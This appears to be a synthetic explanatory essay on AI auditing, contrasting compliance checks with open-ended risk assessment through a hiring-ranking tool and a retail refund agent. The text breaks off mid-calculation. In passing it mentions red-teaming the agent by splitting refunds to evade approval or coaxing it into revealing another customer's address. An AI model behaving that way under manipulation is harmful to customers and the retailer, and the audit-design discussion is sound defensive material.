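# Auditing AI Systems: Compliance Checks Against Fixed Rules and Open-Ended Risk Assessment

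## What an AI audit is and the two ways to conduct one

In an AI audit, an auditor gathers and judges evidence in a structured way about an AI system, or about an organisation that builds or uses one, and reports the result to someone who relies on it. The auditor can do this in two ways. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks the system or organisation against requirements fixed beforehand. In a risk audit, also called open-ended risk assessment, the auditor investigates how the system or organisation works and what could go wrong, without a complete list of requirements.

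*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) dates the field of AI auditing to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms, but the field's models are much older. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces modern auditing to the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited accounts. It also describes a second model, the workplace safety audit, in which an inspector checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law.

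### The basic terms

Imagine two AI systems. The first is a tool that a software vendor sells to employers. It scores job applications and gives recruiters a ranked list. The second is a retailer's customer-service agent, which answers questions, looks up orders and can pay refunds. It runs on a general-purpose language model, a text-producing system that another company trained for a wide range of uses.

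The auditee is the organisation, unit or system provider that the auditor examines. Here, it could be the vendor, the retailer or only the retailer's customer-service department. A criterion is a requirement stated before the audit, against which the auditor judges the evidence. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), allows criteria from many sources, including laws, contracts, industry standards and the auditee's own policies. For example, if the retailer has a policy that an employee must approve every refund above €200, that policy can serve as a criterion. The approval step is a control, a measure meant to prevent or detect a problem. Other controls could include a test before release and a limit on who can change the system.

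Evidence is verifiable information that bears on the question, such as the refund log, the approval records or the account that the approving employee gives in an interview. If the log contains nine large refunds with no approval attached, the auditor records a finding: a problem or gap, together with the evidence for it. (ISO uses "finding" for good results as well, so that a passed check also counts as one.)

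ISO also defines an audit as determining how far the auditee fulfils a set of criteria. Taken strictly, this definition would exclude risk audits. In 2023, Mökander likewise described the method of AI auditing as assessing behaviour against "predefined standards, regulations or norms". The *Blueprint*, which he wrote with two colleagues a year later, defines an audit more broadly, as systematically gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity and communicating the results to the people concerned. The broader definition suits AI better, since auditors will often have to examine systems for which nobody has yet written a full set of criteria. But usage remains unsettled, and what one company calls an audit another may call a risk assessment.

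### Who commissions an audit, and why

ISO's term for whoever requests an audit is the audit client. It may be the auditee itself, a regulator, or a customer.

Regulators want to know whether a system meets a legal standard. New York City's Local Law 144, an early example, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of audit methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, describes the central measurement in these audits, the impact ratio. To compute it, the auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects people from one demographic group by the rate for the group it selects most often.

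Companies that provide or use AI systems have their own reasons to commission audits. They mainly want to find problems before they turn into costly incidents, but they also want to show customers that someone has checked the system. Conflicts of interest are another reason to bring in an outsider. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer racing to release a system has such a conflict, because it must also judge whether the system is too risky to release. Their paper concerns the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, but a vendor of hiring software with a sales target has much the same conflict.

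Audits also serve people who must decide whether to trust a system they did not build. The retailer cannot easily test a language model as thoroughly as its developer can, and would rather rely on an audit that many customers share. Investors have a similar need. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms from their policies altogether because the risks are new and poorly characterised. Audits could supply the data insurers need to price those risks.

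### Compliance audits and risk audits

In the *Blueprint*, Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits from risk audits. Compliance audits compare an entity's actions or properties with predefined benchmarks, so they depend on standards that have already been published. Risk audits "ask open-ended questions about how an AI system works" to identify and reduce risks.

An auditor checking the applicant-ranking tool for compliance might ask whether it selects each group of applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for the group it selects most often. Tests for discrimination in American employment generally use that threshold, according to Bogen. If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 70%, and the tool falls short. In an open-ended assessment, the auditor might ask how recruiters use the ranking and who loses a fair chance as a result.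 The auditor might learn that recruiters never scroll past the first page, or that the tool scores people with career gaps so low that nobody reads their applications. Neither finding depends on a fixed criterion, and comparing selection rates for men and women might not reveal either one.

In a compliance check of the customer-service agent, the auditor might ask whether an employee approved every refund above €200, as the refund policy requires. The auditor then goes through the log, or a sample of it, and counts the refunds that lacked approval. In an open-ended assessment, the auditor might ask what a customer, or someone posing as one, could get the agent to do that the retailer would not want. The auditor has nothing to count at the outset. Possible answers include splitting a large refund into several small ones that need no approval, or coaxing the agent into reading out another person's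 address.

A compliance audit is complete when the auditor has judged every criterion within its scope, but a risk audit has no such endpoint, so the auditor has to decide when to stop looking and justify that decision.

Financial auditors used both approaches long before anyone audited an AI system. According to Mökander, their audits were originally compliance-based, meaning that they verified past transactions against an established baseline. Risk-based auditing emerged in the 1980s. Auditors began assessing a company's processes to prevent problems, and clients came to expect advice on business risks as well as an opinion on the accounts.

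*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), an account of work at the drug company AstraZeneca, makes a similar distinction between "compliance assurance" and "risk assurance". Its compliance assurance compares an organisation's procedures with laws and regulations, a narrower standard than the *Blueprint*'s "predefined benchmarks". Its risk assurance examines how different parts of a business identify and manage risk, whereas the *Blueprint* has the auditor ask how an AI system works. Auditors also use "assurance" for how much confidence an audit's conclusion entitles a reader to have, but in both phrases it names the activity, so "risk assurance" does not imply that the risk is small.

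### The range between the two

Many audits fall between these two descriptions. Bogen arranges assessments by scope of inquiry, meaning how narrow a question the assessor sets out to answer, and for convenience divides the range into four parts: exploratory, structured, focused and specific. A concern about unfair hiring can lead to an audit in any of the four parts.

The 80% test is a specific inquiry because it applies a defined metric to a defined harm. Such results are easy to compare and hard to dismiss. *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face-analysis systems, measured error rates by gender and skin tone. Its researchers say this narrow focus led three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially.

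In a focused inquiry, the auditor still investigates one harm, such as discrimination against older applicants, but uses whatever methods help them understand it. The auditor might examine the tool's training data and then watch how recruiters depart from its ranking when they are allowed to.

A structured inquiry starts from a list of possible harms. For example, an auditor could go through the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and ask how the ranking tool might affect each one. The list determines what the auditor must consider, but the auditor can usually choose how to assess it.

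In an exploratory inquiry, auditors use known problems to guide their search but don't limit it to them. Bogen cites an open-ended study in a hospital, where developers and social scientists looked at what happened when staff began using an AI-powered system. They learned how much depended on the nurses, who interpreted the system's recommendations and communicated them to others. A test of the software's accuracy would probably not have revealed this.

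The two narrower scopes correspond only loosely to compliance audits, and the two broader ones to risk audits. Bogen's "focused" category, for example, includes both studying a single harm from many sides and checking a company's procedures against legal requirements, which are very different jobs for an auditor. A more reliable way to classify an audit is by whether its topics, its method and the result that counts as a pass were settled before it began. With the 80% test, all three are settled. A list of rights settles only the topics, so an auditor working through one is doing mostly open-ended work, even though it looks like a checklist.

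### Who conducts the audit

Bogen rightly treats an audit's independence as separate from the breadth of its questions. Independence concerns how much control the auditee has over what the auditor may examine and ask, and over what happens to the findings. People often confuse the two, assuming that outside inspectors conduct compliance audits and that companies ask themselves open-ended questions in private.

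ISO sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a party with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, audits it. Independent auditing organisations and government agencies conduct third-party audits. Any of these audits can be a compliance check or an open-ended risk assessment. For example, the ranking tool's vendor can have its own staff compute the impact ratio every month or spend a week looking for unfair effects that nobody has thought of. An outside firm could do both jobs too.

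In two audits of hiring software, outsiders examined whether a company's claims about bias in its algorithm were accurate, but the terms of the audits differed. HireVue hired an auditing firm and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. Pymetrics worked with university researchers who published their contract and protocol, received the money as a research grant before delivering results, and kept the right to publish their findings. Bogen counts both audits as moderately independent, though other scholars criticised even the pymetrics arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest. In both compliance and risk audits, such terms may affect how much weight the report's conclusions deserve.

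### What the auditor examines

An auditor also has to know what they are examining. *Auditing large language models* (2023) divides audits into three layers, which the *Blueprint* extends to generative AI in general, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code. A governance audit examines the organisation's procedures and incentives, and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use, including how well it performs and how easily an attacker can extract its training data. An application audit examines the finished product and its effects over time.

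For the customer-service agent, different organizations control the things being audited. A governance audit would naturally examine the company that trained the language model, and a model audit would examine the model itself. An application audit would examine the agent, including the retailer's instructions, the agent's access to orders and its power to pay refunds. The ranking tool is simpler because one vendor may design the model and the product together for a single purpose. An auditor can still examine how the vendor approves a new version, how the scoring model behaves on test applications, or what happens to applicants once an employer uses the tool.

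A good result for one object does not carry over to the next. The language model might pass every test its developer runs and still do damage once the retailer connects it to the payment system. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part, or a simplified version, and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For this reason, they want auditors of the leading developers to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. They also argue that an audit of a company further down the chain, such as the retailer, is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

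What is being audited does not determine whether to use a compliance audit or a risk audit, although the *Blueprint* recommends risk audits mainly for governance and models and compliance audits for applications. For example, an auditor can check an organisation's procedures against a list, or ask an open-ended question about how the organisation would notice that something had gone wrong. According to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), AstraZeneca's 2021 audit covered processes and people and included no technical audit of any individual AI system.

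### Two common confusions

The phrase "risk-based" can be confusing. The EU's AI Act is a risk-based law because its obligations depend on how much danger a type of system poses. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that hiring systems count as high-risk, so the applicant-ranking tool would too if its vendor sold it in the EU. But a conformity assessment, which is used to show that such a system satisfies the Act, compares the system and its documentation with the Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logs, among other things. In certain cases, a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, carries out the assessment.

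This is a compliance audit. Lawmakers used risk to decide which systems the rules should cover, and the assessor then checks whether the provider has followed the rules. Because the rules require a risk management system, this check can be mistaken for an open-ended risk assessment. But an assessor can confirm that the system meets the requirements without finding out which risks the provider has overlooked. ISO also lists a "risk-based approach" among its principles for all audits, but means only that auditors should concentrate on what is significant.

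Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can also cause confusion. It is often open-ended, but Bogen distinguishes two aims that call for different designs. An exercise meant to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who can use the system freely in realistic situations. Specialists may do better at testing whether a particular safeguard holds, working from exact definitions and a set protocol so that they can measure how often it fails.

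For the customer-service agent, a discovery exercise might have fifty people of different ages and backgrounds act as customers for a week and record whatever goes wrong. A safeguard test might consist of 500 scripted attempts to obtain a refund above €200 without approval, with the highest acceptable number of successes fixed in advance. The safeguard test is part of a compliance audit, however hostile the testers are. One team can do both kinds of work. OpenAI, for example, told the red-teamers of GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, to look for novel risks and to stress-test its safeguards against known ones. But the two kinds of results must be interpreted differently. If 12 of the 500 scripted attempts succeed, the safeguard failed in 2.4% of them, and the auditor can compare that result with the limit. The number of problems found in a week of free exploration, by contrast, is not an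 estimate of how many remain.

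## Deciding what to check against rules and what to leave open

An auditor rarely has to choose one approach for a whole audit. The retailer's auditor can count unapproved refunds and try to mislead the agent in the same audit. The harder decision is which harms to check against a fixed criterion and which to explore without one, because the budget limits how much of each the auditor can do.

### The trade-offs

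Fixed criteria make results comparable. If two auditors compute the impact ratio for two ranking tools and get 70% and 85%, an employer can see which tool came closer to equal selection rates. If the auditors had explored the tools freely, one might have recorded three problems and the other eleven, and the employer couldn't tell whether the second tool was worse or its auditor was more thorough. As a partial remedy, Bogen suggests that organisations work from the same list of harms, so they can at least compare how they approached each one.

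Fixed criteria also make each audit cheaper. To check the refund policy, the auditor needs the log and the approval records, and a junior colleague could do most of the work. Open review takes interviews, observation and repeated experiments, and often deeper access. Mökander and colleagues want the auditors of AI developers to have access to facilities, documents and staff, which may require non-disclosure agreements first. Bogen points out that a thorough open assessment can also draw money and attention away from problems the organisation already knows about.

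Enforcement is easier with a fixed criterion because only the facts are open to dispute. The vendor can contest whether its tool's ratio is 70%, but not whether 70% is below 80%. A regulator can therefore penalise a failing result, for example with a fine or a ban on sale. Open reviews give the regulator weaker grounds for acting. According to Bogen, critics fault them for lacking sound sampling or experimental controls, and without a standard method it is hard to show that a review was adequate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, states that without agreed audit procedures in AI security, regulators lack ways to evaluate compliance and organisations lack ways to demonstrate it.

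Predictability matters mostly to the auditee. A vendor that knows the threshold can test its tool and correct it before the auditor arrives. Before an open review, it can only guess what the auditor will object to. But knowing the threshold also lets an auditee prepare for the test instead of fixing the problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites that scandal as a warning about benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers use to measure AI systems. The ranking tool's vendor could do something milder, such as adjusting scores around the usual cut-off until the ratio reached 81% and leaving the rest of the ranking unchanged. Open review is harder to game in this way because an auditee can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen, although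 it may still try to influence where the auditor looks.

Fixed criteria cover only the harms their writers thought of, and this is their main weakness. An auditor can apply them faithfully and still pass a harmful system. Bogen considers exploratory work most useful for new or general-purpose technologies, whose harms people understand poorly, and for cases where experts settled on a metric too early and stopped noticing other effects.

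How much an open review finds depends heavily on who conducts it. Assessors who lack expertise, time or contact with the people affected may miss the problems they set out to find. Fixed criteria make the results depend less on the assessor, but they shift some of the need for skill to the people who write the criteria.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. These terms can confuse auditors, because a technical standard often consists largely of what a lawyer would call rules.

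Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in economic terms and distinguished the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers who write a rule decide in advance what conduct is acceptable, whereas a standard leaves that decision until after people have acted. A rule typically costs more to create, because lawmakers must study the problem before they can set a limit. A standard costs more to use, because people have to work out what it requires of them and a court has to work it out again when it judges what they did.

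Whether a rule is worth writing depends partly on how often similar cases arise. Lawmakers research a rule once, and it then saves a little work for everyone who applies it. If the cases are common and much alike, the work saved soon exceeds the work of researching the rule. If they are rare or varied, it takes less work to wait and judge the few that arise. Selection rates in hiring suit a rule, since an auditor can ask the same question about every ranking tool. A customer-service agent with an unusual combination of powers is closer to the rare case.

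Kaplow's second argument is that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard whose content is settled only later. A vendor that can look up a rule's threshold may test for it during development, so the rule may prevent harm before an audit.

He also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be detailed, although people often complain that rules are crude because they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. For example, a hiring criterion could require a separate ratio for each type of job and a minimum number of applicants. An open review can also be crude, as when an auditor spends one afternoon typing questions into the agent. A fair comparison would set a detailed rule against a careful review, or a crude rule against a quick one.

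Courts publish their reasoning, so each judgment about reasonable care makes the next one easier to predict. The legal analogy is weaker here because auditors usually keep their full reports on a developer's governance private, as Mökander and colleagues note. Open-ended reviews may therefore stay expensive and unpredictable for longer than legal standards do.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a set of criteria costs €400,000 to write and €5,000 per audit to apply, while an open review of the same system costs €25,000. Each audit against the criteria saves €20,000, so the savings cover the cost of writing the criteria after 20 audits.

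Now suppose that the rule misses some harm that the open review would have caught, and that this harm costs people an average of €15,000 per audit. The saving falls to €5,000, and the rule needs 80 audits to break even. In general:

Break-even number of audits = cost of writing the rule ÷ (cost of an open review − cost of applying the rule − extra harm missed per audit)

If the missed harm reached €20,000 per audit, the saving would be zero, and no number of audits would justify the rule.

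Rules also go out of date. Suppose that models change so fast that this rule lasts only a year, and that auditors conduct 30 audits in that time. After subtracting the missed harm, the rule saves €5,000 per audit, or €150,000 in total, but it costs €400,000. Each yearly replacement would lose the same amount. Without the missed harm, the 30 audits would save €600,000, enough to rewrite the rule every year. Even with the missed harm, three companies with 30 audits each could share the rule and save €450,000 in total, slightly more than it costs.

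The harm that rules miss is the hardest figure to estimate. An auditor can take the other figures from past invoices, but nobody can tell what a rule misses without looking beyond it. Even an organisation that relies on rules therefore needs an occasional open-ended review to learn whether those rules are still worth using.

Rules also become easier to write as people learn more about the harm. A rule written too early takes more work to write, misses more of the harm and goes out of date sooner. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of the most capable general-purpose systems start mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and probably move towards specific rules over time. The paper assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new.

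### The three-layered proposal

Mökander and colleagues assign risk audits to two of their three layers, governance and models, and compliance audits to the third, applications. They argue that compliance audits need a comprehensive set of standards, and they think nobody can write one for a system that people can adapt to countless uses and that may show abilities its developers did not expect.

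In the governance audit, the auditor reviews whether the developer's management can catch risks, documents how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what. In the model audit, the auditor tests characteristics that are linked to specific risks, carry over predictably to later uses, and can be tested with existing tools. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing performance, robustness to unexpected input, and data extraction. In the application audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and matches the uses the model's developer intended, then examines the product's effects on people.

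Each audit produces information that the others can use. A model audit might find that the language model behind the customer-service agent often gets consumer law wrong. The retailer's auditor could then check whether the retailer had stopped the agent from answering legal questions. Logs of the agent's mistakes would go back to the developer, and the governance auditor would check whether the developer used them.

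The layers match the approaches less closely than the proposal suggests. Its model audits use standardised benchmarks, which fix the method of measurement in advance. Its application audits include "impact audits", in which the auditor studies only the system's effects on users and the environment, not its intended purpose. Much of that work is open-ended, although it falls in the layer meant for compliance.

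### Whether standards can cover a general-purpose model

The proposal rests on the premise that standards covering "all or even most harms" of generative AI are infeasible. Mökander and colleagues are surely right that standards can't cover all harms, but incomplete standards can still be worth checking against. Car inspectors check brakes even though no standard covers every harm a car can do. The claim that standards can't cover even most harms is stronger, and they infer it from the nature of the technology without counting harms.

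Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that uniform tests for AI overall are unrealistic because its risks are so varied. They cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository that lists over 1,000 of them. But they make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, could reasonably have to pass the same test as any other braking system.

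The share of likely damage that a standard covers matters more to an auditor than the share of possible harms. Wrongful refunds and leaked customer data might account for most of the retailer's likely losses, and a few criteria could address both. It is much less clear whether a few kinds of harm account for most of the damage from a general-purpose model, because so many people use it in ways its developer never sees.

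In 2023, *Auditing large language models* concluded that compliance audits alone were unlikely to provide enough assurance, partly because standards and regulations for language models had yet to emerge. That reason is now dated, because the EU has since adopted the AI Act. According to Schuett and colleagues, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for particularly capable models, to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. As with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, an auditor can check whether a provider has done these things but may still not learn which risks the provider overlooked.

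So the premise supports using other audits alongside compliance audits for a general-purpose model, but not avoiding fixed criteria where good ones exist. It also doesn't establish that compliance audits are enough for applications. Customers can type anything into the customer-service agent, for example, and it has much of the underlying model's flexibility. An auditor would do better to choose the approach for each harm than for each layer.

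### The objection that open review lets companies avoid hard limits

A company that dislikes a fixed limit may welcome an open-ended discussion of risk. *The three challenges of AI regulation*, from the American think tank Brookings, rejects a suggestion by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that AI companies should define reasonable boundaries themselves. It blames the same approach for invasions of privacy and the spread of misinformation on digital platforms. That criticism is of self-regulation, not auditing, but an open-ended review comes close to self-regulation if the company chooses the questions. Bogen warns that institutions that conduct exploratory assessments can avoid the topics that implicate their products most, and may then use an incomplete assessment to justify a release. Under a fixed criterion, the tool with a ratio of 70% fails no matter how its vendor describes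 the problem.

Coglianese and Crum offer the best reply, which is that the law can require an open review. They favour management-based regulation, which requires a company to identify its own risks, write a plan to address them and carry it out. It may also require the company to let outsiders audit the plan. Regulators can add fixed limits where they can specify a risk well. For example, they could require a chatbot to refer users who ask for self-harm instructions to a crisis line. Coglianese and Crum cite evidence from other fields that compulsory planning works. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after food safety planning became mandatory.

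This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from easier cases. People already knew what pollution and food poisoning were and could count them, so outsiders could see whether the plans worked. Good applicants whom a ranking tool has placed too low are much harder to count. Nuclear safety at least shows that a move away from pure compliance need not be a concession to industry. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the American nuclear regulator changed its inspections from compliance-based to "risk-informed" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

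The reply also depends on a capable overseer. Schuett and colleagues combine broad principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties because they assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for them, and they concede that anyone who doubts their assumptions might prefer more rules. If nobody outside the company can choose the topics of an open review or reject its result, the objection stands, and fixed limits are the safer choice even though they will miss some harms. Where such an overseer exists, it makes sense to set the fixed limits first and then have someone other than the audited company choose what the open review examines.

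### Four questions about each harm

An auditor can sort the known harms of a system by asking four questions about each:

1. Does anyone know of the harm?
2. Can the auditor measure it validly?
3. Do the people responsible agree on the acceptable level?
4. Will the criterion outlast the current version of the system?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the auditor should use a fixed criterion. If any answer is no, the auditor should do some kind of open-ended assessment or choose a different criterion.

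The answer to the first question is "yes" for any harm anyone can name, because naming a harm requires knowing of it. Before sorting the listed harms, the auditor therefore has to reserve time to look for unlisted ones. Systems need more of this time if they are new, adaptable, or able to do serious damage before anyone notices. Once an open review finds a harm, the auditor can ask the other three questions about it.

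A measurement is valid if it tracks the harm. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables. An auditor could quickly verify that a ranking tool does not use race as an input, but the tool might still learn to discriminate by race through postcodes. The criterion is precise, cheap and easy to enforce, but meeting it does not show whether the tool discriminates. If no valid measure exists, the auditor should investigate the harm by several methods and explain the evidence, instead of reporting a number that looks more certain than it is.

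People who disagree about the acceptable level, or even about which quantity to limit, can reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants, because the rate at which it wrongly predicted reoffending differed between racial groups. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending in each group.

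Both statements can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B later reoffend. The tool labels 80 people in group A high-risk, of whom 48 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 10% of the rest. But among the people who do not reoffend, the tool labelled 64% high-risk in group A (32 of 50) and only 10% in group B (8 of 80).

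Someone with the authority to choose the criterion has to do so, because more careful measurement would not settle the question. Until then, the auditor can only report both results without a pass mark. Bogen advises evaluators to define the acceptable range before they run a test, which also stops anyone from adjusting it to suit the result. Agreement is further away for safety than for fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that fairness has the 80% test, whereas much safety research still relies on the assumption that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

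The fourth question is easier to answer if the auditor considers a limit separately from the test for it. The refund policy does not mention the language model, so it will still apply after the retailer replaces the model. The 500 scripted attempts to get around the policy will become outdated much sooner, as customers find new ways around it, but the auditor can update the scripts and keep the limit. If a limit is likely to expire, the auditor can use the break-even calculation to decide whether it is worth writing.

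The table applies the questions to some of the harms that the two example systems could cause.

| Harm | Valid measure? | Agreed level? | Lasting criterion? | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool selects women less often than men | Yes, with enough applicants | Yes, where the 80% test applies | Yes | Compliance check |
| Ranking tool gives very low scores for career gaps | Partly: the scores, but not whether they are fair | No | Not yet | Focused study, with no pass mark |
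| Recruiters never look past the first page | Yes, from usage logs | No | Yes, once someone sets a level | Measure it and ask the employer to set a level |
| Agent pays large refunds without approval | Yes, from the log | Yes, in the refund policy | Yes | Compliance check |
| Agent reveals another customer's address | Partly: only for known tricks | Yes: never | The limit, but not the test | Fixed limit, with new attacks at each audit |
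| Agent gives misleading advice about returns | Partly: experts may disagree | No | Uncertain | Expert review of a sample of conversations |

For the ranking tool, an auditor could reasonably spend most of the budget on fixed criteria, because the tool has one purpose, its output is a score, and employment law already supplies a threshold for one of the most serious harms. The open-ended part of the audit can focus on how recruiters use the list. For the agent, most of the budget should probably go to open-ended assessment. Only one of its three listed harms clearly passes all the questions, and its freedom to converse and its power to pay out money make unlisted harms more likely and more expensive.

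Even the refund criterion can be evaded. If a customer splits a €600 refund into three equal parts, the log still shows full compliance. The retailer could fix this by applying the limit to the total refunded on each order. It should also go through the questions again whenever it gives the agent a new power, such as changing a delivery address, because a harm that was trivial before may then justify its own criterion.

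## Carrying out a compliance audit

Once an auditor knows which harms to check against fixed criteria, most of the remaining work is making those criteria precise enough to test. The auditor decides what the audit covers and rewrites each requirement as statements that evidence could prove false. These steps need to come before collecting the evidence and judging how much any failures matter.

### Fixing the scope and the version

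The auditor begins by writing down what the audit covers. For the ranking tool, this might be version 4.2 of the scoring model and its use by three employers to fill warehouse jobs from 1 January to 30 June. For the customer-service agent, the scope should name the version of the language model, the retailer's instructions, the systems the agent can access and its refund limit, because changing any of these can affect what the agent does.

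If the vendor replaces version 4.2 with 4.3 in April, the auditor has two systems to test. To detect unannounced changes, the auditor can record a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The retailer's auditor can't do this for a language model that runs on another company's servers. The best substitute is to record the model's dated version name and ask its provider for notice of changes.

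A narrow scope is legitimate, but readers easily overlook it. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope. (Desai heads Schellman, an American firm that sells AI audits.) The auditor should therefore also list what the audit excluded, for example that nobody tested the ranking tool on office jobs.

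### Choosing criteria and knowing what each can prove

If a law or contract supplies the criteria, the auditor uses those; otherwise, choosing them is harder. The Journal of Accountancy, a magazine for American accountants, notes that it can be difficult to decide what to measure without a comprehensive framework, and that the vendor first has to consider which risks it is trying to reduce. This gives the vendor some influence over its own audit, as it does when the vendor asks to be audited against its own risk framework. The auditor should at least ask why the vendor left out any obvious criterion.

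Criteria come in three kinds, and meeting each kind shows something different. A documentation criterion requires a document with certain contents, such as a written procedure for testing each release of the ranking tool for unequal selection. If the vendor passes, the auditor knows that the procedure exists and covers the required points, but not that anyone follows it. The check can still be worth making. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as slow and optional, and an auditor who can't find out how the vendor prepared its training data will struggle to check much else about that data.

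A process criterion requires people to do something, such as run that test before every release and have a committee review the result. Passing proves that they did so during the period audited, but not that the system is safe. Suppose the test of version 4.2 gives an impact ratio of 70%, meaning that the tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men. The committee discusses the result, records its reasons and approves the release. The auditor has to record a pass because every required step took place, even though the disparity remains.

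Management-system vocabulary distinguishes conformity from effectiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard for companies that provide AI systems, defines conformity as fulfilling a requirement, and effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves the planned results. The vendor's committee conformed to a requirement to review, but whether the review was effective depends on what it was supposed to achieve.

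A measured-outcome criterion sets a limit on a result, such as the impact ratio that New York City's hiring audits report. Passing shows that the system met the limit for one version, one set of applicants and one period. A vendor with no testing procedure could pass by luck and fail with its next release. Process criteria give some reason to expect that later versions will also be tested, so an auditor would do best to combine the two, for instance by requiring a test before each release and forbidding release if the impact ratio is below 80%.

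### Turning a vague duty into tests

Many legal duties are too vague to check as written. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. It specifies that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

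None of this tells the auditor what to count. The table shows one possible translation for the applicant-ranking tool. The thresholds are invented.

| Part of the duty | Test | Kind of criterion | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | The instructions name every type of job for which the vendor has not validated the scores | Documentation | What counts as validating a score |
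| Have the necessary training | Every recruiter completed the training before first opening a ranked list | Process | Whether the training teaches the right things |
| Avoid relying on it too much | Recruiters notice at least 32 of 40 planted scoring errors | Measured outcome | The threshold, and how obvious the errors are |
| Disregard the output | In a test account, a recruiter can move any applicant up the list without a manager's approval | Measured outcome | How much effort is acceptable |
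| Stop the system | An employer can switch off the ranking within an hour and continue from an unranked list | Measured outcome | Whether an hour is fast enough |

The auditor plants errors because the logs record how often recruiters depart from the tool's ranking, but not whether they check it. If recruiters override the tool in only 1% of cases, the ranking may be very good or the recruiters may not be looking. To tell these apart, the auditor needs cases in which the tool is known to be wrong. For example, the auditor could invent 40 applicants, give a qualified forklift driver among them the score of someone without a licence, and see which recruiters notice. This should happen in a test account so that no real applicant loses a place.

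If recruiters notice only 15 of the 40 errors, the auditor has to work out whose failure it is. The vendor may have designed a screen that hides the reasons for a score, which is relevant to Article 14. Or the employer may allow its recruiters twenty seconds per application, which is relevant to Article 26.

Another auditor could reasonably require 38 errors out of 40, or skip the test and accept training records instead. The auditor also has to judge whether passing all five tests amounts to effective oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the topics that technical standards are expected to cover, but until a standard sets the tests, auditors have to write their own. They should put their interpretation in the audit plan and have the client agree to it before anyone sees a result.

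### Testing the design of a control, then its operation

For each control, the auditor asks whether it would prevent or detect the problem if everyone followed it. The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one case from start to finish with the people who handle it.

In a walkthrough of the refund approval, the auditor might discover that the approving employee sees only the amount and a short summary written by the agent. If a customer falsely convinces the agent that a parcel never arrived, the summary repeats the claim and the employee approves the refund. This is a failure of design, so checking hundreds of these approvals would achieve little. The retailer would be exposed even if every refund had been approved as required.

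Suppose the retailer corrects the design by also showing employees the courier's delivery record. The auditor can then test operation, or whether the control worked in practice throughout the period. The auditor needs to state what evidence would satisfy each test. For a refund above €200, that might be an approval logged before the payment by an authorised employee other than the one who requested it. An employee saying "we always check" would not be enough.

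The auditor also has to confirm that the log is complete, because a sample drawn from it can't include refunds that were never logged. If the log lists large refunds worth €1.21 million but the payment company's records show €1.26 million, the missing €50,000 may include refunds that nobody approved.

### What a sample can show

Say that the log is complete and lists 4,000 refunds above €200. The auditor draws 60 at random and finds a valid approval for each one. If a share p of all the large refunds lacked approval, the chance of drawing 60 approved ones would be about (1 − p)^60. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

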